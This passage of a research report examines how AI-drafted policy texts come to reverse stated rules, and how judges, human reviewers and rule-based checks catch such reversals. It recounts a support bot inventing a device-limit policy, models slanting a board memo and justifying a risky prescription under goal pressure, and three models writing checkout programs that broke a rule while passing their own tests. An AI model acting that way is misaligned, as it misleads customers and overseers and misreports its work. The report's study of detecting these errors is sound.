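The shop probably has more than one rule. If it has 40, checking every sentence against every rule means checking 40,000 sentence-rule pairs. If the documents still contain only two reversals, each contradicting one rule, and the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge would raise about 1,200 false alarms and find an average of 1.6 reversals.

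| Check | Reversals flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | False-alarm rate at which half the flags would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 sentences, one rule | 1.6 | 30 | 5% | About 1 in 620 |
| 1,000 sentences, 40 rules | 1.6 | 1,200 | 0.13% | About 1 in 25,000 |

GPT-6 Sol's measured results have the same problem. In the test of explicit instructions, 70% of the answers contained a violation, so about 88% of the model's flags were right. If only five scripts in a hundred contained a violation and its error rates stayed the same, the model would flag about four of those five and 27 clean ones, so only 14% of its flags would be right. These error rates apply to whole answers, so they can't replace the invented rates for single sentences.

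A second judge could recheck the flagged sentences. In the one-rule example, if the second judge had the same rates as the first and their errors were independent, about one false alarm would remain and 59% of the remaining flags would be right. But the two judges together would catch only 64% of reversals, and their errors are unlikely to be independent. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-6 Sol with a model from Perplexity that returns a verdict and a probability but no text. In the tests of internal contradictions, both models were wrong on half of the items that at least one of them got wrong. Majority votes among three such models were also less accurate than the best single model on internal contradictions and on broken instructions.

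Checking only relevant sentences would help more. If 50 of the 1,000 sentences concern refunds and both reversals are among them, the judge would raise between one and two false alarms, and about half its flags would be correct. As with similarity filters, though, the selection could leave out an invented exception.

### The case for AI judges

These error rates are high, but a judge can do things that surface checks can't. It can tell that "store credit is never offered" obeys the rule and "the agent can offer store credit" breaks it, although the two share the important words. It can also allow for recorded exceptions. And it can quote the offending line and give a reason, which makes a false alarm quicker to dismiss.

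A judge could also check each of the shop's three documents against one rule at a time, instead of comparing every sentence with every rule. For 40 rules, that would take 120 questions. It would raise about four false alarms at a rate of 3% per question, or about 16 at GPT-6 Sol's 13% rate for documents without a contradiction. The manager could review either number, but the judge would have to search a whole document for each answer and might miss a single contradictory line.

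The cost of running the judge is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Liu and colleagues paid about $8.50 for GPT-6 Sol to check the 2,294 answers for broken instructions. At that rate, checking the shop's 120 questions would cost about 45 cents, or somewhat more with longer documents and written reasons. The manager's time spent reviewing the flags would probably cost much more.

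## Case reports and the evidence on human review

Someone usually reads a document before it goes out, and may be the last person able to catch a reversed rule. If nobody catches it, a customer may act on it. The best-documented case of this kind also concerns a refund.

### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, quotes the chatbot's reply that customers who "have already travelled" could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date.

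In that reply, the words "bereavement fares" linked to another page of the website, where the airline ruled out bereavement requests made after a customer had finished travelling. The chatbot's reply therefore allowed something the policy excluded, much as the store-credit line does.

Moffatt bought a ticket that day and a return ticket five days later, both at full price, then applied for the reduced fare. A phone call on the first day hadn't cleared up the mistake. The employee on the call estimated the reduced fare at about $380 each way, but the tribunal had no evidence that they mentioned when customers had to apply. In February 2023, another employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

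The airline still refused to pay. It argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected both arguments. He said the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline hadn't explained why the bereavement page was more trustworthy than the chatbot or why customers should check one part of the site against another. Moffatt therefore had no reason to know which was accurate. Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

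The chatbot's answer reversed the airline's written rule on this point, although PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) calls it a fabricated policy. The difference matters for checking because anyone who compared the reply with the linked page could have found the conflict.

The case is much weaker evidence about language models. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI. An employee could have written the wrong answer in advance. The decision may also have limited influence elsewhere because it is a small-claims ruling. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, think South African courts could adopt similar reasoning, but no reported case there has tested it.

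### A device limit that didn't exist

A case from April 2025 did involve an AI system, but it is closer to fabrication than to reversal. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes the case, which occurred at Anysphere, the maker of the coding assistant Cursor. Cursor was logging users out when they switched devices. When one user asked why, an AI support bot that signed its emails "Sam" attributed the logouts to a new login policy. According to eWeek, the bot's email described a limit of one device per subscription as "a core security feature".

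The company had no such policy. The reply spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Cofounder Michael Truell then wrote on Reddit that customers could use several machines and that the company was investigating a bug.

If Anysphere had already promised in writing that customers could use several devices, the email would also have reversed a rule. Truell's correction, "We have no such policy", suggests instead that the bot invented a rule to explain a problem nobody had explained to it. The expired card creates a similar gap in the refund script, but the shop has a rule covering it, so a reviewer can compare the script with that rule. A reviewer at Anysphere might have found nothing to compare the email with, and would have had to ask whether the policy existed.

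### One person's reports of inverted facts

Neither case shows whether the system was given the correct rule. The forum post on goal-oriented factual inversion, which is the source of the board memo that swapped the two parties' rights, describes tests in which the correct rule was given. A procurement professional with more than 22 years of experience wrote the post and tested four leading models in English and Spanish.

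In the contract test, the author posed as a chief executive under pressure to raise money and asked the model for a memo recommending that the board sign a revised contract. The revision removed clauses that protected the company's revenue. The model had earlier interpreted the contract correctly, but its memo presented the deal as favourable and described some of the company's rights as the client's.

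In the clinical test, a patient's chart involved warfarin, a blood thinner, and naproxen, a painkiller that can be dangerous when taken with it. The model warned against the combination and recommended alternatives. When a new request was framed as documentation work, the model wrote a professional-looking medical note justifying the prescription.

The contract memo is the more convincing example of a reversal. The request was for a favourable recommendation, not a false account of who held which rights. The clinical note is more debatable, because a physician can accept a known risk and record the reasons. But the author says nobody had told the model the risk was manageable.

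This is one person's account, and it doesn't count how many runs went wrong. The scenarios were artificial, and the published logs are redacted. A third test, which used a will, was informal. The author acknowledges that the set of tests is small and asks for peer review. No independent replication seems to have followed. Even the author, who was testing the model and knew the contract, missed the swapped rights at first and published an article that described the memo as an ethical failure, then later corrected the article.

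*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) reports a controlled test of a related question, whether an institution's goals change how a model presents fixed facts. Each of its 160 scenarios describes a person facing a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, and gives six facts about it, three favourable and three adverse. Each model summarised the facts twice, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with a goal such as increasing adoption.

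Across 12 model configurations, the summaries included 99.6% of the adverse facts in the neutral condition and 98.5% when the model had a goal. Even if reversed facts accounted for that whole drop, they would make up only about 1% of the adverse facts. The true share could be higher, because the small model that matched summaries to facts might have counted a reversed fact as included.

The wording changed much more. An AI judge gave each mention of a fact +1 if its wording favoured the goal, −1 if it worked against the goal, and 0 if it was neutral. The average score rose by 0.20, equivalent to one mention in five rising by one point. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". Favourable facts also tended to move ahead of adverse ones. In the 20 legal scenarios, most models showed almost no distortion, which makes the contract memo look less typical.

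Still, *JANUS* can't show whether the forum author's results would replicate. It measures misleading summaries of true facts, not false statements, and its prompts gave the model a goal but left the conclusion open, whereas the request for the memo dictated one. A closer replication would repeat that request many times, with and without the financial pressure, and check every claim against the contract.

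The wording of a question can also create pressure. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on questions in law, medicine, finance and robotic simulations, and found that high accuracy on individual phrasings didn't guarantee consistent answers when the phrasing changed but the facts stayed the same. A manager who asks "How should agents offer store credit for expired cards?" may therefore increase the risk, because the question presupposes that the shop allows it. This is a guess, since the benchmark tests answers rather than documents.

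### Details that change between drafts

A model can also change a detail without any obvious pressure to do so. In *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, Ehrlich (2026), a certified appellate specialist who uses AI in his own practice, describes what he calls factual drift in legal drafting. As a model revises a document over several sessions, it may change a date, a contract's dollar amount, a witness's occupation, or which party is the plaintiff, without marking the change in the new draft.

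He gives no counts, but his account fits the DELEGATE-52 results, in which models damaged documents over a series of unrelated edits. If a model changed "the shop pays the return postage" to "the customer pays the return postage", the policy would still read normally.

Ehrlich recommends comparing each new draft with the previous one, for instance with a word processor's tool for marking changes. That would expose a changed party or amount, but not the store-credit line, which was in the script's first draft. The tool also marks every change, so after a thorough rewrite the important one could be among hundreds.

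Corrections don't always last either. In one of Ehrlich's cases, another AI tool had wrongly reported that the Supreme Court had agreed to review a key decision. Ehrlich told the model this was false, but it raised the supposed review again in several later sessions. He got a clean analysis only after starting a session with no access to the project's history. Old material may have kept supplying the error, as outdated notes did in the file-lock experiments.

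### Why careful reading misses a reversal

Ehrlich distinguishes two kinds of proofreading. In recognition-based proofreading, readers look for things that seem wrong, such as a typo or an awkward phrase. In verification-based proofreading, they compare each claim with its source. Readers using the first method can miss fluent errors because nothing in the text seems wrong. He argues that expertise can make this problem worse, because experts fill in what they expect a passage to mean.

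The *Moffatt* decision is an example, though no AI is known to have been involved. It lists ticket prices of C$794.98 and C$845.38, which add up to C$1,640.36, but gives the total as C$1,630.36. It also gives the sum of C$380, C$62.12 and C$22.11 as C$474.23, which is C$10 too much. With both sums corrected, the damages would be C$670.88 instead of C$650.88. A reader can follow every step of the reasoning without noticing either error unless they redo the sums.

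An accurate document can also make a reader check the next one less carefully. Ehrlich once checked a case the first two times it appeared in a brief, and both passages were right. At the third mention, the AI had added an invented quotation that summarised the case well. He already considered the case verified, and he caught the quotation only just before sending the brief on for filing. The shop's manager could make the same mistake by reading the phone script more quickly after seeing the refund rule stated correctly in the policy and the FAQ.

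Verification takes time, though. If a document set has 200 sentences and comparing one sentence with one rule takes five seconds, checking them all against the refund rule would take about 17 minutes. Checking them against 40 rules would take about 11 hours, possibly longer than writing the documents by hand. These timings are invented, but they illustrate why a reviewer may read for sense and check only what looks doubtful. A reviewer working this way could miss a sentence that reverses a rule but reads plausibly.

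### What reviewers caught in an experiment

Biro and colleagues measured how well physicians catch errors in AI drafts, in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. The PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the design. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed the errors before they "sent" the replies.

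According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians (65% to 75%) failed to deal adequately with the errors. This count includes physicians who noticed a problem but only partly corrected it, so the share who saw nothing wrong may be lower.

With so few physicians, the exact rate is uncertain. If 14 of 20 fail, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 48% to 85%. The rate could also differ in real conditions. Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts, and reviewers who see them less often may stop looking for them, but a physician might read more carefully when a real patient is waiting for the reply.

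The participants were all physicians, so comparing them with one another can't show whether expertise helps. It does show that expertise wasn't enough.

Reviewers may miss errors partly because they spend time on other faults. In a study presented in July 2026, researchers at Dartmouth compared AI-generated replies with what physicians would write, using 146,000 real conversations between more than 10,000 patients and their doctors. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate details. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) stresses the extra editing these faults create. The study measured that editing burden, not the errors physicians missed. But someone who spends a minute shortening a reply may feel they have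 checked it, even if they never compared its claims with the patient's record.

Errors in medical replies differ from reversed rules, so Biro's figures don't give a detection rate for the refund script. The closest comparisons are with the people who read LegalWiz documents and the novelists who read long stories, and both groups missed most of the planted errors.

People may catch more violations when they check for one rule at a time. DRIFTBENCH's raters labelled each constraint separately and caught violations that the AI judge missed. Their task was closer to verification, whereas reading a whole document for any error relies more on recognition. No experiment described here had the same people review the same texts both ways, so the difference could also come from the texts or the kinds of error.

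### Errors that nobody reports

*Moffatt* shows that a reversed rule can reach a customer and cost a company money, and the Cursor case shows that an invented one can drive customers away. Neither gives a rate, because a reversal becomes a public case only if someone notices it and then reports it:

$$\text{expected reports} = N \cdot r \cdot a \cdot b$$

A company can expect N × r × a × b public reports of reversed rules, where N is the number of texts it sends out, r is the share that reverse a rule, a is the chance that someone notices a reversal, and b is the chance that a noticed reversal becomes public. Suppose a company sends out 100,000 chatbot answers and one noticed reversal in ten becomes public. If one answer in 1,000 reverses a rule and people notice 10% of the reversals, the company can expect one public report. If one answer in 100 reverses a rule and people notice 1% of the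 reversals, it can still expect only one report, even though the error rate is ten times higher.

The reversals that become public are also unrepresentative. Moffatt noticed the error because the chatbot promised money that the airline then refused to pay. If the chatbot had wrongly said that the airline had no bereavement fares, Moffatt might have paid full price and never found out. If the airline had paid, there would have been no dispute and no decision. Likewise, a caller who accepts store credit for an expired card has little reason to complain, and the shop may learn of the reversal only when someone checks its accounts.

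Errors inside an organisation may be even less visible. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* gives examples of a chatbot telling an employee that leave is unavailable or that a contract needs no legal review. It also notes that a chatbot can describe a policy correctly and then misapply it to one person. An employee who believes the answer won't report it. A lack of software alerts is no more reassuring than a lack of employee reports, since the drift guard that Frias audited never raised an alarm.

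PYMNTS reports that Lloyd's of London launched cover in May 2025 for claims against businesses whose AI products underperform. The insurance records will be an incomplete source of evidence because they will include only the errors that led to a claim.

A company's own logs could give a better estimate. The Mondaq article argues that one wrong answer may oblige an organisation to find out whether it affected other users. After Moffatt complained, Air Canada could have searched for every conversation about bereavement fares and counted how many contained the same promise. The count would include customers who never complained, and dividing it by the total number of those conversations would give an error rate for that one question. The decision doesn't record whether the airline did this search.

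## Trials of checks built from the rule itself

A check built from a rule turns the rule into a test and applies it to the text, so a sentence doesn't pass just because it sounds like the rule. Air Canada would have been running such a check if it had compared every chatbot answer about bereavement fares with its policy. Several teams built software to do this in 2025 and 2026, but most tested it on rules, programs or agents' actions, and few tested it on finished prose.

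### The procedure for one rule

To check the refund rule, the manager would extract it from wherever she recorded it and give it an identifier, so that every warning can name the rule it concerns. She would also write down when the rule applies and what exceptions it has:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | REFUND-1 |
| Source text | "Refunds go only to the original card; store credit is never offered." |
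| Applies when | The shop owes a customer a refund |
| Requires | The money goes to the original card, and nobody offers store credit |
| Exceptions | None, even if the card has expired |
| Test case | "My card has expired. Can I have store credit?" The answer must be no. |

Keeping the source text lets software check the record. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes a system that searches the original document for each extracted rule's source text and discards the rule if it finds no close match. The system also finds passages that state requirements but have no matching rule, and tries again to extract rules from them. These checks catch invented and missing rules, but not a record that quotes the rule correctly and gets the "Requires" entry wrong.

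The entry about expired cards is useful even though the rule already contains "never", because models sometimes make mistakes when a rule leaves its scope open. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, had two models write short programs under rules such as "invalid input must raise an exception", meaning the program must stop with an error. Whenever a model broke a rule, the rule had left open which inputs it covered. For example, one program was supposed to reject two lists of different lengths, but the model didn't treat the mismatch as invalid. Across 19 combinations of task and model, the general rule failed twice, and a version that spelled out its scope never failed. The difference is small, but spelling out the scope takes only a line.

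A checker can also apply an exception too readily. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark in which models apply written policies to conversations, found that models often applied an exception because of one related phrase, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. If the shop allowed store credit when a bank had closed the customer's account, a checker might wrongly excuse the line about expired cards.

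The next step is to find the sentences that the rule governs. Taking every sentence about refunds, cards or credit adds some irrelevant ones, but it is safer than using a similarity filter, which could miss the store-credit line. A model then judges, for each sentence, whether an agent who follows it could do something that REFUND-1 forbids or skip something it requires. This check is narrower than the general prompts to reflect in DRIFTBENCH, which named neither a rule nor a sentence.

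When a check built from the rule gives an unclear answer, the sentence goes to a person. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a trial of this approach, in which a model checked 11 loan applications against 36 rules (396 checks). The model could judge compliance, report missing information or request manual review. It usually reported missing information because a rule referred to another document that it couldn't open, and its requests for manual review came from two unclear rules. The model also wrongly flagged some rules as broken. In another case, it identified that an application needed a policy exception but marked the rule as met because the application mentioned the exception.

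*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes a stricter system that rejects anything its records don't cover. The system gives each check a code, including one for whether the source supports a negation, and rejects any claim about status that has no check. If the shop did the same with exceptions, the store-credit line would fail because REFUND-1 lists none.

### Errors in the extracted rule

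If the record of a rule reverses it, every check built from that record will enforce the reversal. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) uses models to turn policies into machine-readable rules, and reports that the models drop qualifiers, assign rules the wrong scope, and blur "may", "should" and "shall". In *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), a model turned a permission to close a complaint with the consumer's consent into an obligation to close it. The model made this error with an early prompt but not with later ones.

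Checks that use formal logic can still miss contradictions. A solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true. According to *VERAFI* (2025), Amazon's Bedrock service already has checks that translate written policies into such statements. But a solver can test only the statements it receives. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) shows that changing ">" to "<" in a formal rule can leave the solver's verdict unchanged. Suppose the shop accepts returns within 30 days and a model records this as "after more than 30 days". If the solver tests only whether some return could qualify, both versions pass.

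One remedy is to compare each extracted rule with its source sentence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested this on rules about who may use which resources. A model found 94.6% of 650 planted errors, including all 120 swaps between permission and prohibition. As in the tests of entailment models, it did less well on natural errors, in this case those the extraction software had actually made. Together with some fixed checks, it sent 73 of 714 sentences to review and caught 24 of 31 errors. A second model caught 26, and the two together missed four.

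Another remedy is to have two models formalise the rule separately. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) does this in the Formal Context Protocol, a system that checks AI-written work against the original request. In its hardware study, all 98 formal versions written by models were well formed, but only 44 matched the intended meaning. Each of the 45 disagreements between two models revealed a real error. When the models agreed, they were right nine times and wrong twice.

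Disagreement is therefore a good reason to ask a person, but skipping that step is only weakly justified when there is agreement. In one of Shashank's ten programming tasks, both formalising models and all three models that wrote the programs interpreted an ambiguous phrase in the same unintended way. The protocol certified three violations in that task, whereas trusting the programs' own tests would have certified all 33 across the ten tasks. The protocol's caution also creates work, since it accepted at most 31 of 104 formal versions without review for the reference hardware designs.

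### Rules that conflict with one another

Even a correct record doesn't help if no text can obey all the rules. Another of Shashank's tasks is to program an online checkout that gives free shipping on orders of $50 or more and must never charge less when a customer adds items. A $49.99 cart costs $54.98 with shipping, so adding one cent's worth of goods lowers the charge to $50.00. Three Claude models noticed the conflict, but each wrote a program that broke one of the two rules and passed its own tests.

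Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, looked for such conflicts in the OpenAI Model Spec, a public document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. They split it into 405 rules, each with an identifier, a level of authority, a condition and a required behaviour. They also attached relevant examples and exceptions from elsewhere in the document. Leaving that context aside, two rules with the same authority conflict if

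$$\exists s:\; P_1(s)\wedge P_2(s)\wedge \neg\exists b\,\big(Q_1(s,b)\wedge Q_2(s,b)\big)$$

Here s is a situation, b is a possible behaviour, P is a rule's condition and Q is its requirement. Two rules conflict if some situation triggers both and no behaviour in that situation satisfies both. Rules at different levels don't conflict in this sense, because the higher one takes precedence.

Xie and colleagues sorted the rules by topic into 32 groups because checking every pair would have taken more than 80,000 comparisons. *Arbiter* (2026) uses a similar shortcut on the instructions for the coding assistant Claude Code. It labels each passage by scope and by whether it is an order, a prohibition or advice, which cuts the number of comparisons from about 15,680 to between 100 and 200.

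Claude Opus 5 examined each of the 32 groups five times. It could report a conflict only if it described a concrete situation, explained why no behaviour would satisfy both rules, and showed that nothing else in the document resolved the problem. It reported 13 conflicts, and two reviewers confirmed five of them.

In one confirmed case, a developer asks for only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", to feed directly into another program. One rule requires the model to give the output without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises.

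| Method | Conflicts reported | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 |
| Rules grouped by section, evidence required | 8 | 1 |
| Rules grouped by topic, no evidence required | 221 | 3 |
| Rules grouped by topic, evidence required | 13 | 5 |

Grouping by topic helped because conflicting rules were often in different sections. Requiring evidence removed most of the false reports, many of which concerned conflicts that an exception or example already resolved.

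Nobody knows how many conflicts the method missed. Xie and colleagues write that the number of reports levelled off at the fifth pass, but that was the last pass, so more passes might have found more. OpenAI's developers responded positively and began internal discussions, but that doesn't mean they accepted all five as defects.

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found conflicts in ordinary instruction files for coding agents, too. The researchers' software flagged 28 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed 16 of them. One file listed two different folders for new components.

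### A conflict that the wording doesn't show

Some conflicts appear only when a model applies the rules. Mitsui gave two models a store of twelve rules and asked each to write a program that calculates n(3n − 2). One rule required the program to preserve the type of number it received, and another required it to reject invalid input, including "type violations". With only the type rule, both programs accepted 3.5 and returned 29.75. With all twelve, both rejected 3.5 because it wasn't a whole number. Removing the invalid-input rule fixed this, but removing any other rule, apart from the type rule, didn't.

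When Mitsui asked each model which existing rules conflicted with the type rule, neither named the invalid-input rule in five attempts. Running the program on 3.5 exposed the problem at once.

This is only one pair of rules, so it doesn't give a failure rate for comparing texts. In another test, Mitsui wrote rules to oppose existing ones. One model identified nine of the eleven opposing pairs, and the other identified five. Conflicts that changed a program's behaviour were rare. Even with opposing rules in the store, such conflicts damaged 3 of 51 recorded decisions in one trial and none of 19 in another.

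Mitsui calls the record that exposed the conflict a decision pin. It consists of an open question, a test input and the result that a person chose. To ensure that the input separates the possible answers, a model writes two programs intended to differ only on the question, and software keeps the input only if the programs give different results. Of 600 ordinary test suites written by three models, 42.7% had no test that could distinguish the two possible decisions.

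The test case in REFUND-1 applies the same idea to prose. The manager could give a model only the finished script, ask it about the expired card, and compare its answer with the recorded one. "How do I get a refund?" would be a poor test because the faulty script still leads to the correct answer. To find a better question, she could write one script that offers store credit and one that doesn't, then keep only questions whose answers differ between the two scripts. This might expose an invented exception even if it is worded differently from the rule, but only in a situation she had thought to record. Mitsui tested pins on short programs, so their value for documents is unproven.

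### Guarding actions and labelling sentences

Software can directly enforce some rules about actions. Shashank built a returns assistant for an online store, with eleven rules, seven tools and a "Talk to a human" button. Before any model ran, a solver found a conflict in the rules in 0.18 seconds. If a customer pressed the button on the first turn, the assistant had to hand over to a human at once, but it also had to ask, before ending, whether the customer needed anything else. Shashank had planted this conflict, so finding it doesn't show how well the solver would handle a real shop's rules.

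A 91-line guard program checks each action the model proposes and either allows or blocks it. If the rules are read literally, the guard enforces eight of the nine that can be checked, whatever the model proposes. The ninth is part of the planted conflict, so the guard couldn't have enforced all nine. Without the guard, compliance with every rule depended on the model. The solver's first example of what could go wrong in that case was a $406 refund on the first turn.

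In 18 trial conversations, the guard never had to block an action. But when a customer failed verification twice, none of the three models proposed the required hand-off, and the software forced it.

The guard could stop the assistant from issuing store credit but not from promising it in a message. Air Canada had to pay because of a promise alone.

The protocol checks text by having models label each sentence, for instance as describing a feature or a benefit, and then testing the sequence of labels. Shashank tried this on a ten-instruction prompt for a product-launch email. The solver proved in 12 seconds that the prompt, read literally, was impossible to satisfy, because it required a greeting, three features and three benefits in a body of "under 7 sentences". An AI judge passed all three models' emails on every item because it didn't count the greeting toward the limit, which is also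 defensible.

The result depends on the labels being correct. Two models disagreed on one label out of 189, but they also agreed on two that were wrong according to the reference answers, and one of those changed a verdict. For the refund script, the label would be something like "offers store credit". A model still has to decide whether that label fits a sentence, which is most of what detecting the reversal requires.

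### Documents generated from a rule store

The trials closest to the shop's document set come from Centific, a company that prepares data for AI training. *GUIDE* (Dalmia, Thoppanahalli and colleagues, 2026) and *SAGE* (Sedigin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describe software that extracts rules from clients' guidelines, stores each one under a stable identifier, and generates documents such as staff instructions and job descriptions from the stored rules. Human reviewers check contradictory or doubtful rules before the software uses them.

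| | GUIDE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | 120 | 120 |
| Rules extracted | 3,896 | 3,896 |
| Documents generated | 812 | 812 |
| Hallucinated rules, simpler baseline | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Hallucinated rules, full system | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Generated documents approved automatically | 29.8% | 54.2% |
| Sent to human review | 52.0% | 42.8% |
| Rejected | 18.2% | 3.0% |

The papers share several authors and their counts match exactly, so they almost certainly describe one system and should count as one result. But about 242 of 812 documents were approved automatically in one paper and 440 in the other, and neither paper explains the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked for contradictions in GUIDE and Qwen2.5-VL did so in SAGE, so the scoring changed, and the documents may have changed too. Either way, the automatic approval rate doesn't measure how many documents follow their rules.

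The drop in hallucination from 15.7% to 3.2% is also weaker evidence than it looks. It applies to the extracted rules, not the finished documents. The software counted a rule as hallucinated if its embedding had a cosine similarity below 0.40 with every sentence in the source. A reversed rule usually scores far higher than that against its original, so the software could count it as faithful.

It's also unclear which part of the system caused the drop. The baseline extracted rules and wrote documents in one pass, without the checks or the rule store. In Sedigin and colleagues' breakdown, the checks deleted only 117 duplicates and sent other doubtful rules to reviewers, so the two-stage extraction may have caused part of the drop.

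The scores for finished documents have similar gaps. SAGE measures how many rules a document covers by cosine similarity, so a reversed rule could count as covered. Its contradiction check compares the sections of a document with one another, not with the rules. Experts who labelled 300 extracted rules without seeing the AI judge's verdicts agreed with the judge on 93% of them. The human checks on finished documents were less thorough, with one expert inspecting outputs from 10 to 15 source documents. The researchers also inspected the rules that scored too low to count as covered and found no true omissions, but a reversed rule could score too high to be included in that inspection.

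The review seems manageable. For one complex source document, SAGE needed 23 to 31 minutes of human review, while the company estimated that doing the whole job by hand would take about 24 hours.

### Rules that a program can't test

Only nine of the eleven rules for the returns assistant were checkable, and Shashank leaves people to judge qualities such as tone and helpfulness. A shop's policy could include many uncheckable rules, such as "refund customers promptly". Each checkable rule also needs its own test, much as DELEGATE-52 needed a separate parser for each field.

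Xie and colleagues avoided formal logic because it tends to blur the differences between "may", "must" and "should". Their method can handle rules that can't be run as code, but it depends on a model's judgement, and eight of its 13 reports were wrong. A solver answers dependably about the formula it is given, but that formula may misstate the rule. The shop could sensibly have software enforce limits on who can issue store credit and have a model compare sentences with the rule.

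Most of these results come from the people who built the systems. Shashank worked alone, chose the planted defects, and used only Claude models. Mitsui also worked alone, and built both the method and the benchmark. Outsiders can't repeat the Centific trials on the same material, because the clients' guidelines are confidential. No trial tested whether rule-by-rule checking finds more reversed sentences planted in a set of documents than a judge reading each document whole does.

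Shashank ran one test on requests that other researchers had written. They had rewritten 20 programming problems into 60 versions, each ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. The protocol completed reviews of 53 of the 60 and raised a question backed by a solver result on 34 of them. The same model without the protocol, told to ask questions before writing any code, asked questions about roughly 56 of the 60.
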